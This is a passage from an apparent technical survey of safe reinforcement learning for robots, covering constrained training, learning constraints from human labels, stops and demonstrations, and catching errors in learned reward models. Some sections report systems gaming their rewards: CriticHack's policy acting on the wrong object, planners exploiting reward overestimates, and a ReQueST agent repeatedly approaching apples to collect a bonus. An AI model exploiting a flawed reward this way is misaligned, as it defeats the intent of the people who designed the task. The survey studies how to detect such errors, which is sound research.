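The paper's title refers to how the number of episodes grows as the robot aims for a policy closer to the best. Without a constraint, the bound for a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode is about

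H·S²·A / ε²

where ε is the acceptable shortfall. A limit during exploration multiplies this by 1/Δ² and adds a term that depends on κ but not on ε. Here Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

For a fixed cost limit, the extra factor is constant but can be large. Δ can't exceed the limit, so a limit of 0.05 means a factor of at least 400. If the limit also changes after exploration, the bound grows by another factor of the same kind, for a total factor of at least 160,000.

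Even without these factors, the method is far from practical for real robots. If an engineer divides the arm's situation into just 1,000 states, with 10 actions, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a bound of 100 billion handovers. A second version of SWEET replaces the number of states with a smaller number of hidden features. With ten features, its bound for this example is larger, about 100 trillion handovers. This version also needs a list of candidate models that includes the true one. These are worst-case bounds, and a real problem might need far fewer handovers, but Huang and colleagues didn't test either version on a robot.

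The baseline is also essential. Xiong and colleagues' reward-free algorithm uses no baseline under the stricter step-by-step constraint, and it violates that constraint during exploration by a total that again grows roughly as √(S·T).

### Constrained training for large robot policies

A *vision-language-action* model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Such a model has far too many parameters for Bayesian optimization, and engineers rarely have the exact geometry that a control barrier function needs. Several groups have therefore turned to constrained reinforcement learning. SafeVLA (2025) was an early example and has become a standard point of comparison.

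*SafeDojo* avoids risky trials by training inside a *world model*, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot made certain movements. The reward comes from a second network that estimates from the video whether the task is succeeding. A third network predicts the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step, and the average over the 16 riskiest steps gives the cost. A multiplier combines the reward and the cost. The collision examples all came from a simulator, so collecting them didn't require crashing a real robot.

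The researchers tested it on simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

| Method | Task completed | Completed without a collision | Collision-free share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 75% |
| Starting policy with a filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 88% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 83% |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 53.3% | 83% |

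*SafeDojo* has the best overall results, but its advantage over SafeVLA comes from completing more tasks. The tasks it completes are no more likely to be free of collisions. In a second test, the obstacles were farther from the target but along the robot's path, a layout that neither method had trained on. The two methods completed 49.6% and 49.5% of these tasks without a collision. On a real Franka arm, *SafeDojo* completed 76% of its attempts, and 70% of all attempts were completed without a collision. The paper advises caution because there were few real trials.

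The filter in the second row comes from *VLSA* (2025), which criticizes constrained training such as SafeVLA's for making safety a soft objective instead of a hard rule enforced while the robot runs. The table gives that criticism some support, since the filtered policy has the highest share of collision-free successes, but it also completes far fewer tasks. *SafeDojo* ran this comparison and attributes such filters' difficulties to the need for precise geometry and camera calibration.

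#### A multiplier that hardly has time to move

The starting value of the multiplier made a large difference. On one task, a starting value of 0.1 gave 38% safe success, 0.2 gave 58%, and 0.6 gave only 26%. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier has little time to adapt, which in theory would make the starting value irrelevant. With a predicted cost of about 0.1 against a limit of 0.2, each update lowers the multiplier by 0.005, so 20 updates lower it by 0.1.

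When the reward model changes, the multiplier would therefore still be near the value it reached under the previous one. This problem didn't arise in *SafeDojo*, because its measure of task success stayed fixed during training. If an engineer replaced that measure with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, the best starting value might change with every refit, and someone would have to search for it again, though they could do so inside the world model.

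*SafeDojo* also shows that a policy can satisfy a cost limit in training and still be unsafe. The selected policy's predicted cost was 0.101, half the limit, yet many of its completed tasks still involved a collision. The paper notes that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

A handover would need a better measure of cost than the labels in *SafeDojo*, which record only whether the robot touched an obstacle, not how hard. When the arm hands someone a cup, their fingers may well brush the gripper, and the measure has to distinguish that from a blow to the wrist.

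## Can a robot learn its constraints from people too?

Constrained reinforcement learning needs a cost function, which engineers usually write. But nobody has a formula for some dangers, such as startling a person during a handover, and what startles one person may not bother another. The methods in earlier sections used people's labels to guide the tuning of a few settings. A more ambitious approach is to learn the whole constraint from people and then plan new tasks under it.

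Most of the methods below learn only the constraint and assume that the robot already knows its reward. Learning the two together from the same person is harder, because one misunderstanding can distort both the reward and the constraint.

### Why not put the danger into the reward?

A robot could learn a single reward that includes a penalty for danger, but the right size of penalty depends on the task. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, using a simulated car that had to choose from a set of ready-made controllers. In the basic task, the car earned reward for holding a target speed. The researchers treated preferences such as staying in lane and keeping away from other cars either as penalties or as constraints. They then changed the goal to pulling over and, separately, changed the traffic so that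 three vehicles blocked the road.

The penalty from the basic task was too strong to let the car pull over in the first scenario, and too weak in the second to stop it from trying to drive between the vehicles in its way. The constrained car pulled over in the first and stopped in the second, without any retuning. Each scenario needed its own penalty, and even with the smallest one that kept it within its limit, the car earned less reward than it did with the constraint.

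Sometimes no penalty works even for one task. In the previous section's example of careful and fast handovers, the best policy within the cost limit is fast one time in five. With a penalty below 2 per unit of cost, the arm is always fast, and with a penalty above 2, it is always careful. At exactly 2, every mix of fast and careful handovers scores the same, and so does always being fast, which is five times over the limit.

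Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that in some problems, at least one unsafe policy is optimal under every reward this approach could infer. They also prove that a single shared penalty can't always explain the behavior of two people who obey the same limits but want different things. One method in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to separate the constraints from the task after learning a reward. It attributes as much of that reward as possible to the task and carries only the remainder over to new tasks.

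A robot can still follow a learned constraint when its goal changes. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot learned from demonstrations to avoid four cups, and it still avoided them when its starting points and goals moved.

Transferring a learned constraint to a different robot is harder. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), methods that infer constraints from expert demonstrations recover something close to the set of states from which the robot can no longer avoid failing, rather than the failure states themselves. That set depends on how the robot moves. For example, a constraint learned from an arm that can stop within 37.5 centimetres at full speed would allow that speed 40 centimetres from someone's face. An arm that brakes two-thirds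 as hard would need about 56 centimetres to stop from the same speed, so the constraint would not prevent a collision.

### Labels on stretches of behaviour

The simplest signal is a judgment of whether something the robot has just done was safe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, an algorithm that learns from such judgments. An evaluator watches a whole run, then labels each segment "unsafe" if anything unsafe happened in it. Because the label doesn't identify which state was unsafe, RLSF gives every state in a segment the segment's label, and treats a state as unsafe if it has appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

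If the labels are correct, a truly unsafe state appears only in unsafe segments, so RLSF never classifies an unsafe state from the labeled segments as safe. It can, however, classify safe states as unsafe. For example, every handover starts with lifting the cup, so if each segment is a whole handover and 12 of the first 20 go wrong, RLSF classifies lifting the cup as unsafe. Because RLSF makes only this kind of error, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, and a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and cover every state. If a person overlooks half of the rough grabs, RLSF may well classify the rough grab as safe.

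Shorter segments cause fewer false alarms but require more labels. In the driving tests, the evaluator labelled each step separately because the untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have contained a violation.

RLSF requests labels only for runs that contain enough states that have not been labelled before. In one comparison it made about 1,950 queries and did better than other ways of choosing runs that had a budget of 2,000. The learned cost function also worked for a simulated robot with a different body, after Chirra and colleagues excluded measurements of the first robot's own motion from the function. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 40, the second robot's average cost was 37 with the transferred cost function and 41 with the true one.

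All of these experiments took place in simulation, and a script with access to the true cost supplied the labels. The robot is not safe while it learns, because it acts first and receives labels between rounds. Its first rough grab therefore happens before any label could prevent it.

### Comparisons of danger

People can also say which of two trials was more dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) combines these comparisons with labels that mark trials as safe or unsafe, because comparisons alone don't show where the limit between safe and unsafe lies. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary trial exactly at that limit.

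A limit on average cost is also difficult because it requires an accurate estimate of how bad the worst trials are. Suppose nine handovers out of ten are 1 unit below the limit and the tenth is 20 units above it. The average is 1.1 units above the limit, so the policy is unsafe. But the Bradley–Terry formula already gives a trial 4 units above the limit a 98% chance of an "unsafe" label, so training on the labels does little to raise the estimate from 4 to 20. If the estimate stays at 4, the estimated average is 0.5 units below the limit and the robot wrongly classifies the policy as safe.

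The team's algorithm, PbCRL, counters this by training the model to give unsafe trials estimates more than a distance δ above the limit. This raises the estimates for unsafe trials, but not necessarily by enough. If a δ of 1 raised the worst handover's estimate from 4 to 5, the average would still be 0.4 below the limit. PbCRL later adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe trials matches the share that people report. In this example both shares are already one in ten, so δ would stay the same.

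In simulation, the correction helped considerably. The table shows the average true cost on three navigation tasks:

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

RLSF kept costs low but performed poorly, and its reward on the third task was negative. Li and colleagues attribute the poor performance to false alarms caused by segment labels. When Chirra and colleagues labelled every step of a similar Goal task, RLSF earned nearly as much reward as a learner given the true cost.

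Each method had 20,000 queries, which a program answered without mistakes. If each query compared two half-minute handovers, a person would need about 330 hours to watch them all. For 18,000 of the queries, the recordings came from a robot that had trained with the true cost, which is the information PbCRL was supposed to learn. PbCRL relies on a multiplier during its own training, so it has the same lack of protection described earlier. Its theorem guarantees only that the policy eventually converges to a local optimum.

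### A push in the right direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with real people and a real robot in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*. The robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, a method called model predictive control (MPC). Its plans must satisfy a constraint that is a weighted sum of known features, and it learns the weights from people's corrections. A correction is a push or a key press that gives a direction, such as "left" or "up". The robot ignores how hard the person pushes.

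At first, the robot considers every combination of weights within a box. When someone corrects it, the robot infers two things: that the push would improve its current plan under the person's own constraint, and that the plan was not yet unsafe, since a correction after a crash is useless. Each inference rules out the weights on one side of a flat cut through the box. The robot always acts on weights near the centre of what remains, so with r weights, every correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. The number of corrections it needs is therefore at most

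K = ln(V_target / V_box) / ln(1 − 1/r)

rounded up, where V_target is the volume of a ball of weights that the person would accept.

For a simulated two-joint arm with five weights, the formula gives an upper bound of 69 corrections, but the arm needed 25 to 30. With ten weights and the same ranges and tolerance, the bound would be 314. The guarantee is practical only when an engineer can name a few features that matter.

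The method can also detect that the box doesn't contain the right weights. When it doesn't, the cuts push the remaining candidates towards the edge of the box, so the algorithm reports a failure if the centre is very close to the edge after the maximum number of corrections. In a pendulum test with too small a box, it stopped after seven corrections. That test did not cover a missing feature. If the arm's features described only position and speed, but the person was worried about a hot cup, there might be no weights that fit the corrections.

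Fifteen people tried the method in two simulated games and then on a real Franka arm, which had to pour water into a sink while moving past it. In each game, 89% of attempts succeeded, with about 16 corrections each. On the real arm, 84% succeeded, with about seven corrections. Most failures came from wrong corrections, which can permanently rule out the right weights.

The arm relied on people to keep it safe during learning. The method assumes that people step in before the robot crosses their limit, and participants had an emergency stop in case they were too late. The researchers also sealed the watering pot's nozzle until each person was satisfied. This sensible precaution would also work for handovers, where the arm could learn with an empty cup.

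The experiments give mixed evidence about whether learned constraints transfer to new tasks. In one game, a drone had to fly through a gate towards targets that were all above it. People mostly corrected the drone near the top edge, so it learned nothing about the bottom edge and would probably hit it on the way to a lower target. In the pouring task, the arm's built-in objective was only to reach the far side of the sink. The tilt that poured the water came from the learned constraint, so that constraint would be unsuitable for carrying a full cup.

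### Stopping the robot

A person who doesn't know how to correct a robot can still stop it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that stops narrow down a reward less than comparisons do, because a stop only compares a run with its own beginning. But a stop has an advantage over a comparison for learning constraints, because it marks a particular state as unacceptable.

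*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses a few stops to build a warning region with a guaranteed limit on its average miss rate. The robot records its state at each stop, and the region contains every state within some distance of a recorded one. The method for choosing that distance relies on the next stop resembling the earlier ones. With 19 recorded stops, the next one makes 20, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be the one furthest from its nearest neighbour, so the new stop has a 5% chance of being that one. A region built on this rule will miss at most 5% of future unsafe runs on average, whatever the robot or the task. With fewer than 19 stops, the only region that can guarantee a 5% miss rate is one that covers every state.

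If one handover in ten would become unsafe, a 5% miss rate means that one in 200 of all handovers becomes unsafe without a warning. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor measure of distance between states can produce a warning region that covers most good handovers.

The guarantee also applies only to the policy that the person watched. When new comparisons change the reward model, the arm moves differently and may become unsafe in places where nobody has stopped it. The guarantee then doesn't hold until the person has watched the new policy and supplied new stops. Using the region to improve the robot also changes its policy, so the theorem doesn't cover the improved version. The evidence that it is safer comes from test flights. Feldman and colleagues had a quadcopter switch to a backup mode when its plan entered the region, and it flew more safely in 30 real flights across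 six navigation tasks.

The danger to people during learning depends on how the stops are collected. Feldman and colleagues let people stop simulated runs or label videos, which is harmless if the simulation is realistic. With a real arm, the person has to press the stop button before contact, because the force peaks much faster than anyone can react.

### How can a robot learn about danger without meeting it?

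Labels, comparisons and stops all require examples of behaviour that is bad, or at least about to turn bad. This makes the problem circular, because the robot needs a constraint to keep it out of the unsafe region, but it can learn that constraint only if someone shows it the region, describes it or lets the robot enter it.

One approach is to collect examples of states that are close to dangerous. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) observe that researchers can't ask demonstrators to risk hurting themselves or damaging the robot. They propose asking for "potentially dangerous" states, which the robot would have to pass through before reaching a dangerous one, so a robot that avoids them can't reach the dangerous states. The method learns a control barrier function from these states and safe demonstrations while it also learns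 a reward.

In their simulations, code generated the outer ring by collecting 1,024 states within a set distance of an obstacle. The researchers could do this because they already knew what the danger was, knowledge that is missing for a handover that feels rough. The share of runs with a collision fell from 61% to 31% for a drone among 32 obstacles, and from 100% to 80% for a car among 16. Some collisions remained because the barrier condition was only one term in the training objective and no filter enforced it.

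#### Learning only from safe behaviour

Demonstrations that are known to be safe avoid the circle. CoCoRL (Lindner et al., 2024) learns from people who share limits but may want different things, and it doesn't require information about what they want. It describes each demonstrator's behaviour by the average totals of a few features. Suppose one carer's handovers keep the cup near the person's face for 2 seconds with 10 degrees of tilt on average, and another's for 1 second with 30 degrees. CoCoRL accepts any behaviour whose averages lie on the line between these two, such as 1.5 seconds and 20 degrees. It doesn't accept 2 seconds with 30 degrees, because that combination isn't on the line.

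A blend of safe demonstrations is also safe if each cost is a weighted sum of the features. The blend's cost is then an average of the demonstrators' costs, with the same weights, and an average of numbers below a limit is also below it. The demonstrations can be clumsy, as long as they are safe. Without further assumptions, no set of behaviours larger than the set of these blends is guaranteed to be safe.

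In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from computer-generated demonstrations of left and right turns at an intersection, then drove straight across without breaking the limits. It also stayed safe when aggressive drivers replaced cautious ones, although the proof doesn't cover that change. Inverse reinforcement learning often broke limits that conflicted with its reward, such as the speed limit. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When it couldn't find a policy inside its safe set, it fell back on a controller that waited before the intersection.

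Of the methods in this section, CoCoRL comes closest to being safe while it learns the constraint, because the robot doesn't have to act until it has learned the constraint. But the robot still has to find a policy that satisfies the constraint, and in the driving tests this search relied heavily on random exploration. An engineer would have to run the search in simulation, or use a method such as SOOPER that stays within a limit during learning.

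The guarantee also covers only averages, which the robot has to estimate from a finite number of demonstrations. With three features, two limits and ten demonstrators, the theorem requires about 9,000 recorded handovers from each demonstrator to keep the average cost within 0.1 of its limit with 95% probability. This assumes that each step costs at most 1 and that costs are discounted by 10% with each step. The demonstrations, like a safe seed, must also be safe for the person who will use the robot.

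#### Starting strict and relaxing the limit

The remaining option is to start with a limit that is certainly strict enough and relax it as evidence arrives, but this is slow. ACOL, the algorithm from the 2022 driving study, lets the simulated car break the constraint while it learns, and it queries only controllers that might be acceptable and would outperform the best one known to be acceptable. Even so, it needed about 100,000 simulated yes-or-no answers with its theoretical guarantee, or about 1,000 with confidence bounds that the researchers tuned by hand.

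Lindner and colleagues also tested a cautious learner that, once it had found an acceptable option, tried only options it already knew to be acceptable. It got stuck in every problem except a simple one with ten options in a row, where it needed far more trials than ACOL. In that problem, the constraint value rose in a straight line from zero and only the first few options were acceptable. If all readings are equally noisy, a trial at the far, unacceptable end gives the learner at least 20 times as much information about the slope as a trial at the last acceptable option.

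For the cup-handing arm, the cautious approach can be tolerable if the arm learns only a comfort limit below the fixed limit of 25 newtons. Suppose the comfort limit starts at 10 newtons, and the arm runs only handovers it can certify, from its force readings, as within the current limit. After three handovers without a complaint, it raises the limit by 1 newton. Someone who finds anything above 16 newtons too rough would have 21 comfortable handovers before the limit reached 17. If they complained at the first rough one, the arm would lower the limit to 16 and keep it there.

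The arm still has to cross the person's limit to find it, but by at most 1 newton if they report it straight away. If they report only half of the rough handovers, and all three at the new limit of 17 newtons are rough, there is a one in eight chance that they report none and the arm moves on to 18. Waiting for six handovers at each step would cut that chance to one in 64, but the person would go through 42 handovers before the arm reached 17.

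## How can errors in the learned reward be caught before they cause harm?

A robot arm can stay within every limit on force and distance while handing someone a full mug of hot tea, and still spill it on their fingers or frighten them. Engineers can add a constraint for each harm they foresee, but they won't foresee every harm. The only protection against the harms they miss is a reward model that rates such handovers as bad. If the reward model is wrong about them, someone has to find the error before the arm acts on it.

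### Where the errors come from

People sometimes give wrong answers. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), crowd-sourced comparisons matched the true ranking on 73% of pairs for a simulated two-legged runner and 64% for a simulated one-legged hopper. More comparisons will average out these mistakes if people make them independently, but not if everyone makes the same mistake, for instance because the camera angle hides a spill.

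The robot can also have the wrong model of how people choose. The simulated people in the study by Tung and colleagues gave extra weight to rare losses, treating a 1% chance of a loss as if it were roughly 6% to 12%. If such a person turns down fast handovers because one in a hundred spills, a learner that assumes they weigh outcomes by actual probability will overestimate their dislike of spills by a factor of 6 to 12, making the arm too cautious. The more dangerous error is for the arm to take too much risk. If the person has only compared recordings in which the tea definitely spilled or definitely didn't, the arm may learn the right penalty for a spill and then accept a 1% risk that the person would refuse. More data didn't solve the problem in these simulations.

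People's preferences also change over time. Someone might prefer a firm handover to a gentle one in their first 20 comparisons, then get tired and prefer the gentle one in the next 10. A reward model that counts all 30 answers equally will still rate the firm handover about 0.7 higher on the Bradley–Terry scale, although the person no longer wants it. Giving recent answers more weight helps, but it makes the estimate noisier because it relies on fewer answers.

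### How the robot finds the reward model's mistakes

The last source of error is the robot's search for a high reward. An arm that scores hundreds of possible handovers and picks the highest-scoring one is likely to pick one whose reward the model overestimates, because overestimation raises a handover's score.

Bakshi and Bose measured how much damage this does. Their simulated robots started with a policy copied from earlier behaviour. At each step, a planner generated 256 random variations on that policy's plan, scored them with a reward model, and carried out an average of them weighted towards the highest scores. The planner used an exact simulator, so it predicted the outcome of each plan without error.

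In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and the copied policy succeeded in all 10 runs. One of the researchers then compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores, and 97.6% of the answers that expressed a preference were correct. A planner that slightly favoured high scores still opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but when it favoured them more strongly, it failed in all 20.

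More labels helped in some tasks. With 2,000 simulated comparisons, a hard search became safe in the drawer task, but it cut the true return from 977 to 319 in a task that involved sliding a plate. Across the study, the reward models predicted between 75% and 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, so high accuracy on those comparisons is weak evidence that a planner can safely use the model.

A more useful quantity is σ, the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the plans that the planner is considering. If there are N plans and the robot picks at random from the k with the highest predicted rewards, its true gain over picking from all N is at least

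predicted gain − σ·√(N/k − 1)

Suppose the predicted rewards of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. Picking the single best plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8, but the guarantee is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2, so this choice could do far more harm than good. Picking at random from the better half has a predicted gain of only 0.8, but the guarantee is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so it is certain to help a little on average.

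Bakshi and Bose use this to set how hard the robot searches. They estimate σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals, and if σ is as large as the spread of the predicted rewards, the robot doesn't search at all. This was the safest remedy they tested, but it was still slightly worse than not searching, keeping 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. The rule also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the 100 pairs. Having people label the planner's own behaviour helped most.

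Watching the success rate is not enough to catch these errors either. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy with a reward model that scores camera images. The policy's success rate at opening a drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object. The reward model scored successes highest, but it scored some wrong-object attempts above the failures they replaced, so training increased both successes and wrong-object attempts. The effect appeared again on a physical robot. Similarly, a handover that spills a little may score higher than one that never reaches the person, so an arm could learn to spill more often even as its share of good handovers rises. Luo and colleagues can check for this problem before training from how the reward model scores the starting policy's own failures.

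### Making the mistakes in a learned simulator

If people should label the behaviour that the planner favours, and that behaviour may be dangerous, it makes sense to show it to them in simulation first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method for this called ReQueST:

1. The robot learns a *dynamics model* from recordings. This model predicts what will happen after each action and serves as a simulator.
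2. The robot uses the simulator to imagine behaviour, and a person labels it.
3. The robot refits its reward model to the labels and imagines new behaviour. This continues until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
4. Only then does the robot act in the real world, planning with both models.

In ReQueST, the robot asks a person to label four kinds of behaviour. Labels for behaviour with the highest predicted reward expose overestimates, such as a high reward for a fast handover that spills. Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward adds examples of danger, which are otherwise scarce. The robot also trains several reward models and asks about behaviour on which they disagree. Finally, it asks about behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled, in case the models agree but are all wrong.

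To find each query, the robot searches for the imagined behaviour that maximizes

usefulness + λ·log(probability under the simulator)

A high λ keeps the scenes realistic, and a low λ allows stranger ones. The best value depended on the task. Realistic scenes were needed in a car-racing game, while a simple navigation task needed scenes of places the robot could not easily reach in training, because it began training far from a trap that the finished robot would start near. In the navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position without visiting any of them while it learned the reward, and the finished robot never entered the trap. Methods limited to queries about real behaviour failed 75% of the time. However, a program rather than a person answered all the queries, and the dynamics model was learned from random exploration, which would not be safe for a robot arm near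 a person.

#### The 2022 test with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced both with people. The task was to collect three apples in a simulated 3D world without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring, and together they recorded 15,000 runs of up to 15 seconds. The robot learned its dynamics model from these recordings.

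The feedback took only another 10 person-hours. For each imagined clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the robot was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour, and the next 200 showed behaviour with the highest or lowest predicted reward. Simpler labels of "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" worked badly, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the robot eating an apple.

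Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. It ended up better at the task, though, collecting all three apples while the ReQueST agent collected two.

Contractors caused all the falls during ReQueST's training by making mistakes while they explored. The researchers had not tried very hard to prevent these falls, and expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. Leaving the unsafe recordings out of the training data made no significant difference to the finished robot's safety, so nobody needs to demonstrate an accident. Someone could steer the cup-handing arm through the recorded handovers with cold water in the mug. Safe reward-free exploration could also supply recordings, if engineers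 already have a safe baseline policy.

The method works best when danger is visible in advance, as when a robot walks towards an edge. Rahtz and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor and nothing looks wrong until the cup slips. They suggest recording similar accidents with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator will generalize to porcelain. A mug of tea is a slightly easier case, because a person can see it tilt before anything spills.

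The study also shows how an error can enter the reward after people have checked the reward model. The contractors' curves gave high values for being near an apple, so the researchers added a bonus for eating it. The robot received this bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. It sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, and came back to do it again. The imagined clips were designed to test only the learned part of the reward, not the bonus, which the researchers had written by hand.

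#### Letting people crash in the simulator

ReQueST needs a lot of computation to find its queries, and the person has to stay available between rounds. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let the person create the examples. The person plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and can crash as often as they like. They then compare pairs of clips and say whether safety was the reason for their choice.

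A person's reason for a preference changes how the reward model learns from it. With one sensible choice of weights, an ordinary preference counts as a 75% chance of choosing the better clip, and a preference for safety reasons counts as 100%. In the Bradley–Terry model, 75% corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1, but no finite difference gives 100%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two clips' rewards. In tests with real users in a car-racing game, these reasons could make the car significantly safer in the respects people had named, sometimes at the expense of its performance or other aspects of safety. Someone who chooses a handover "because the other one spilled" would give the arm the same kind of information.

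### What happens when the simulator is wrong?

ReQueST is only as safe as its simulator is accurate. If the simulator shows a spill that would not happen, the arm rules out a good handover. Leaving out a spill that would happen is more dangerous, because the person approves a handover that will scald them and the arm then treats it as safe.

The second error may be hard to avoid. Rahtz and colleagues trained their simulator to minimize the average error over the pixels of small images (96 by 72). A few drops of tea would cover so few pixels that leaving them out would barely increase that error. Their simulator also produced blurry images, apples that faded in and out, and long predictions that degraded into a jumble of colours. They told contractors to give a neutral score of zero to anything too blurry to judge. That instruction is reasonable for an annotator, but it means that a dangerous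 scene the simulator draws badly can get a neutral reward instead of a negative one.

In principle, engineers could test the finished robot in the simulator before releasing it, but Rahtz and colleagues could not do this because their simulator did not stay coherent for a whole run. They instead chose the reward model's training settings according to how well the robot performed in the actual game, which they acknowledge would not be possible in the real world. The study therefore leaves open how to check that a robot is safe before release, although it shows that ReQueST can avoid most unsafe trials during training.

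A robot can also check each action just before taking it. *WAtcher* (2026) predicts a video of what a proposed action will lead to and uses it to decide whether the action is safe. On two sets of real-robot data, adding the video raised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, from 75.6% to 81.0% and from 72.1% to 77.4%. If the check is equally accurate on both kinds of case, it still misses about one unsafe action in five.

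### PrioriTouch: exploring on a simulated body

Madan and colleagues' bed-bathing robot uses a simulator that engineers built, so it doesn't need thousands of recordings. A camera above the bed estimates the user's posture, and the robot places a simulated body, called a *digital twin*, in the same position. After a complaint, the robot draws back and uses the twin to work out which contacts should have priority.

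The system, called PrioriTouch, starts from a survey of 98 adults, half of whom reported a disability. They marked where on the body they would accept a robot's touch, choosing from 37 regions. The researchers used the answers to set each starting force threshold:

threshold = 0.7 × pain limit × (how often people chose this region ÷ how often they chose the most popular one)

If the pain limit is 100 newtons and people chose a body region half as often as the most popular one, the threshold is 35 newtons. This is a cautious starting point, but it treats willingness to be touched as a measure of how much force is comfortable. Someone may not mind a robot touching their arm and still want it to be gentle.

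The robot then has to rank the contacts. Seven body regions can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so PrioriTouch fills one position at a time, choosing the region with the highest upper bound on reward. The same optimistic rule sends the cup-handing arm towards fast, stiff handovers, but here it is used on a simulated body, so it can't hurt anyone.

The simulated learning took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the robot learned more about the user. Eight people without visible mobility limitations compared PrioriTouch with a simpler method that gives priority to whichever contact exceeds its threshold the most. Seven of them preferred PrioriTouch. If people had no real preference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 3.5% of the time. Their average ratings out of 5 were:

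| | Simpler method | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Perceived safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The difference in safety is tiny compared with the ratings' standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7. People may have preferred PrioriTouch mainly because it washed them better.

Madan and colleagues also tested a less accurate twin. When the simulated body's shape matched only 75% as well, the robot needed about 12% more feedback. They describe this increase as modest, and it is, but users give feedback when a contact is uncomfortable, so a worse simulator means more discomfort for the person in the bed. The test changed only the body's shape, not how soft it was or how it moved, and participants in the user study were told to keep still, whereas a real patient may flinch.

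Feedback in words adds some error of its own, because the robot has to estimate how many newtons a phrase like "it hurts a bit" corresponds to. But describing discomfort is much easier than giving a number in newtons, and 10 of 11 people in a separate study preferred it.

### Optimism for learning, caution for acting

Even after a lot of feedback, several rewards may still fit everything the person has said. Suppose they have only compared handovers of a nearly empty mug. Under reward A, faster is better. Under reward B, faster is also better, but a spill is very bad. Both rewards predict the same answers so far, and the robot considers A 90% likely and B 10%. Now someone fills the mug. The table gives each handover's reward compared with the slow one:

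| Handover | Reward A | Reward B | Average | Average of the worst 30% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Fast | 2 | −6 | 1.2 | −0.67 | −6 |

A robot that maximizes average reward picks the fast handover, even though there is a 10% chance that it is a terrible choice. A robot that plans for the worst case picks the slow handover. A robot that averages over the least favourable 30% of its beliefs picks the medium handover.

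An optimistic robot picks the fast one, because reward A gives it the highest value in the table. This is a good choice for learning, because the person would prefer fast to slow 88% of the time under reward A and less than 1% of the time under reward B. If the person prefers slow twice in a row, the probability of B rises from 10% to 89%. So optimism is useful in a simulator or when the mug holds cold water, but caution is better when it holds hot tea.

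Some methods are optimistic even when they act. The algorithm in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers every reward that fits the data, runs the policy with the highest value under any of them, and uses the result as its next query. It guards against the worst outcomes that chance could produce, but it is still optimistic about what the person wants. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid part of the problem by computing the best trajectory directly from the learned reward instead of finding it by trial and error. Their robot arm first trains several reward models and asks people to rank motions that should reduce its uncertainty. The person may still have to stand near the arm during those motions to judge them.

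#### Inverse reward design

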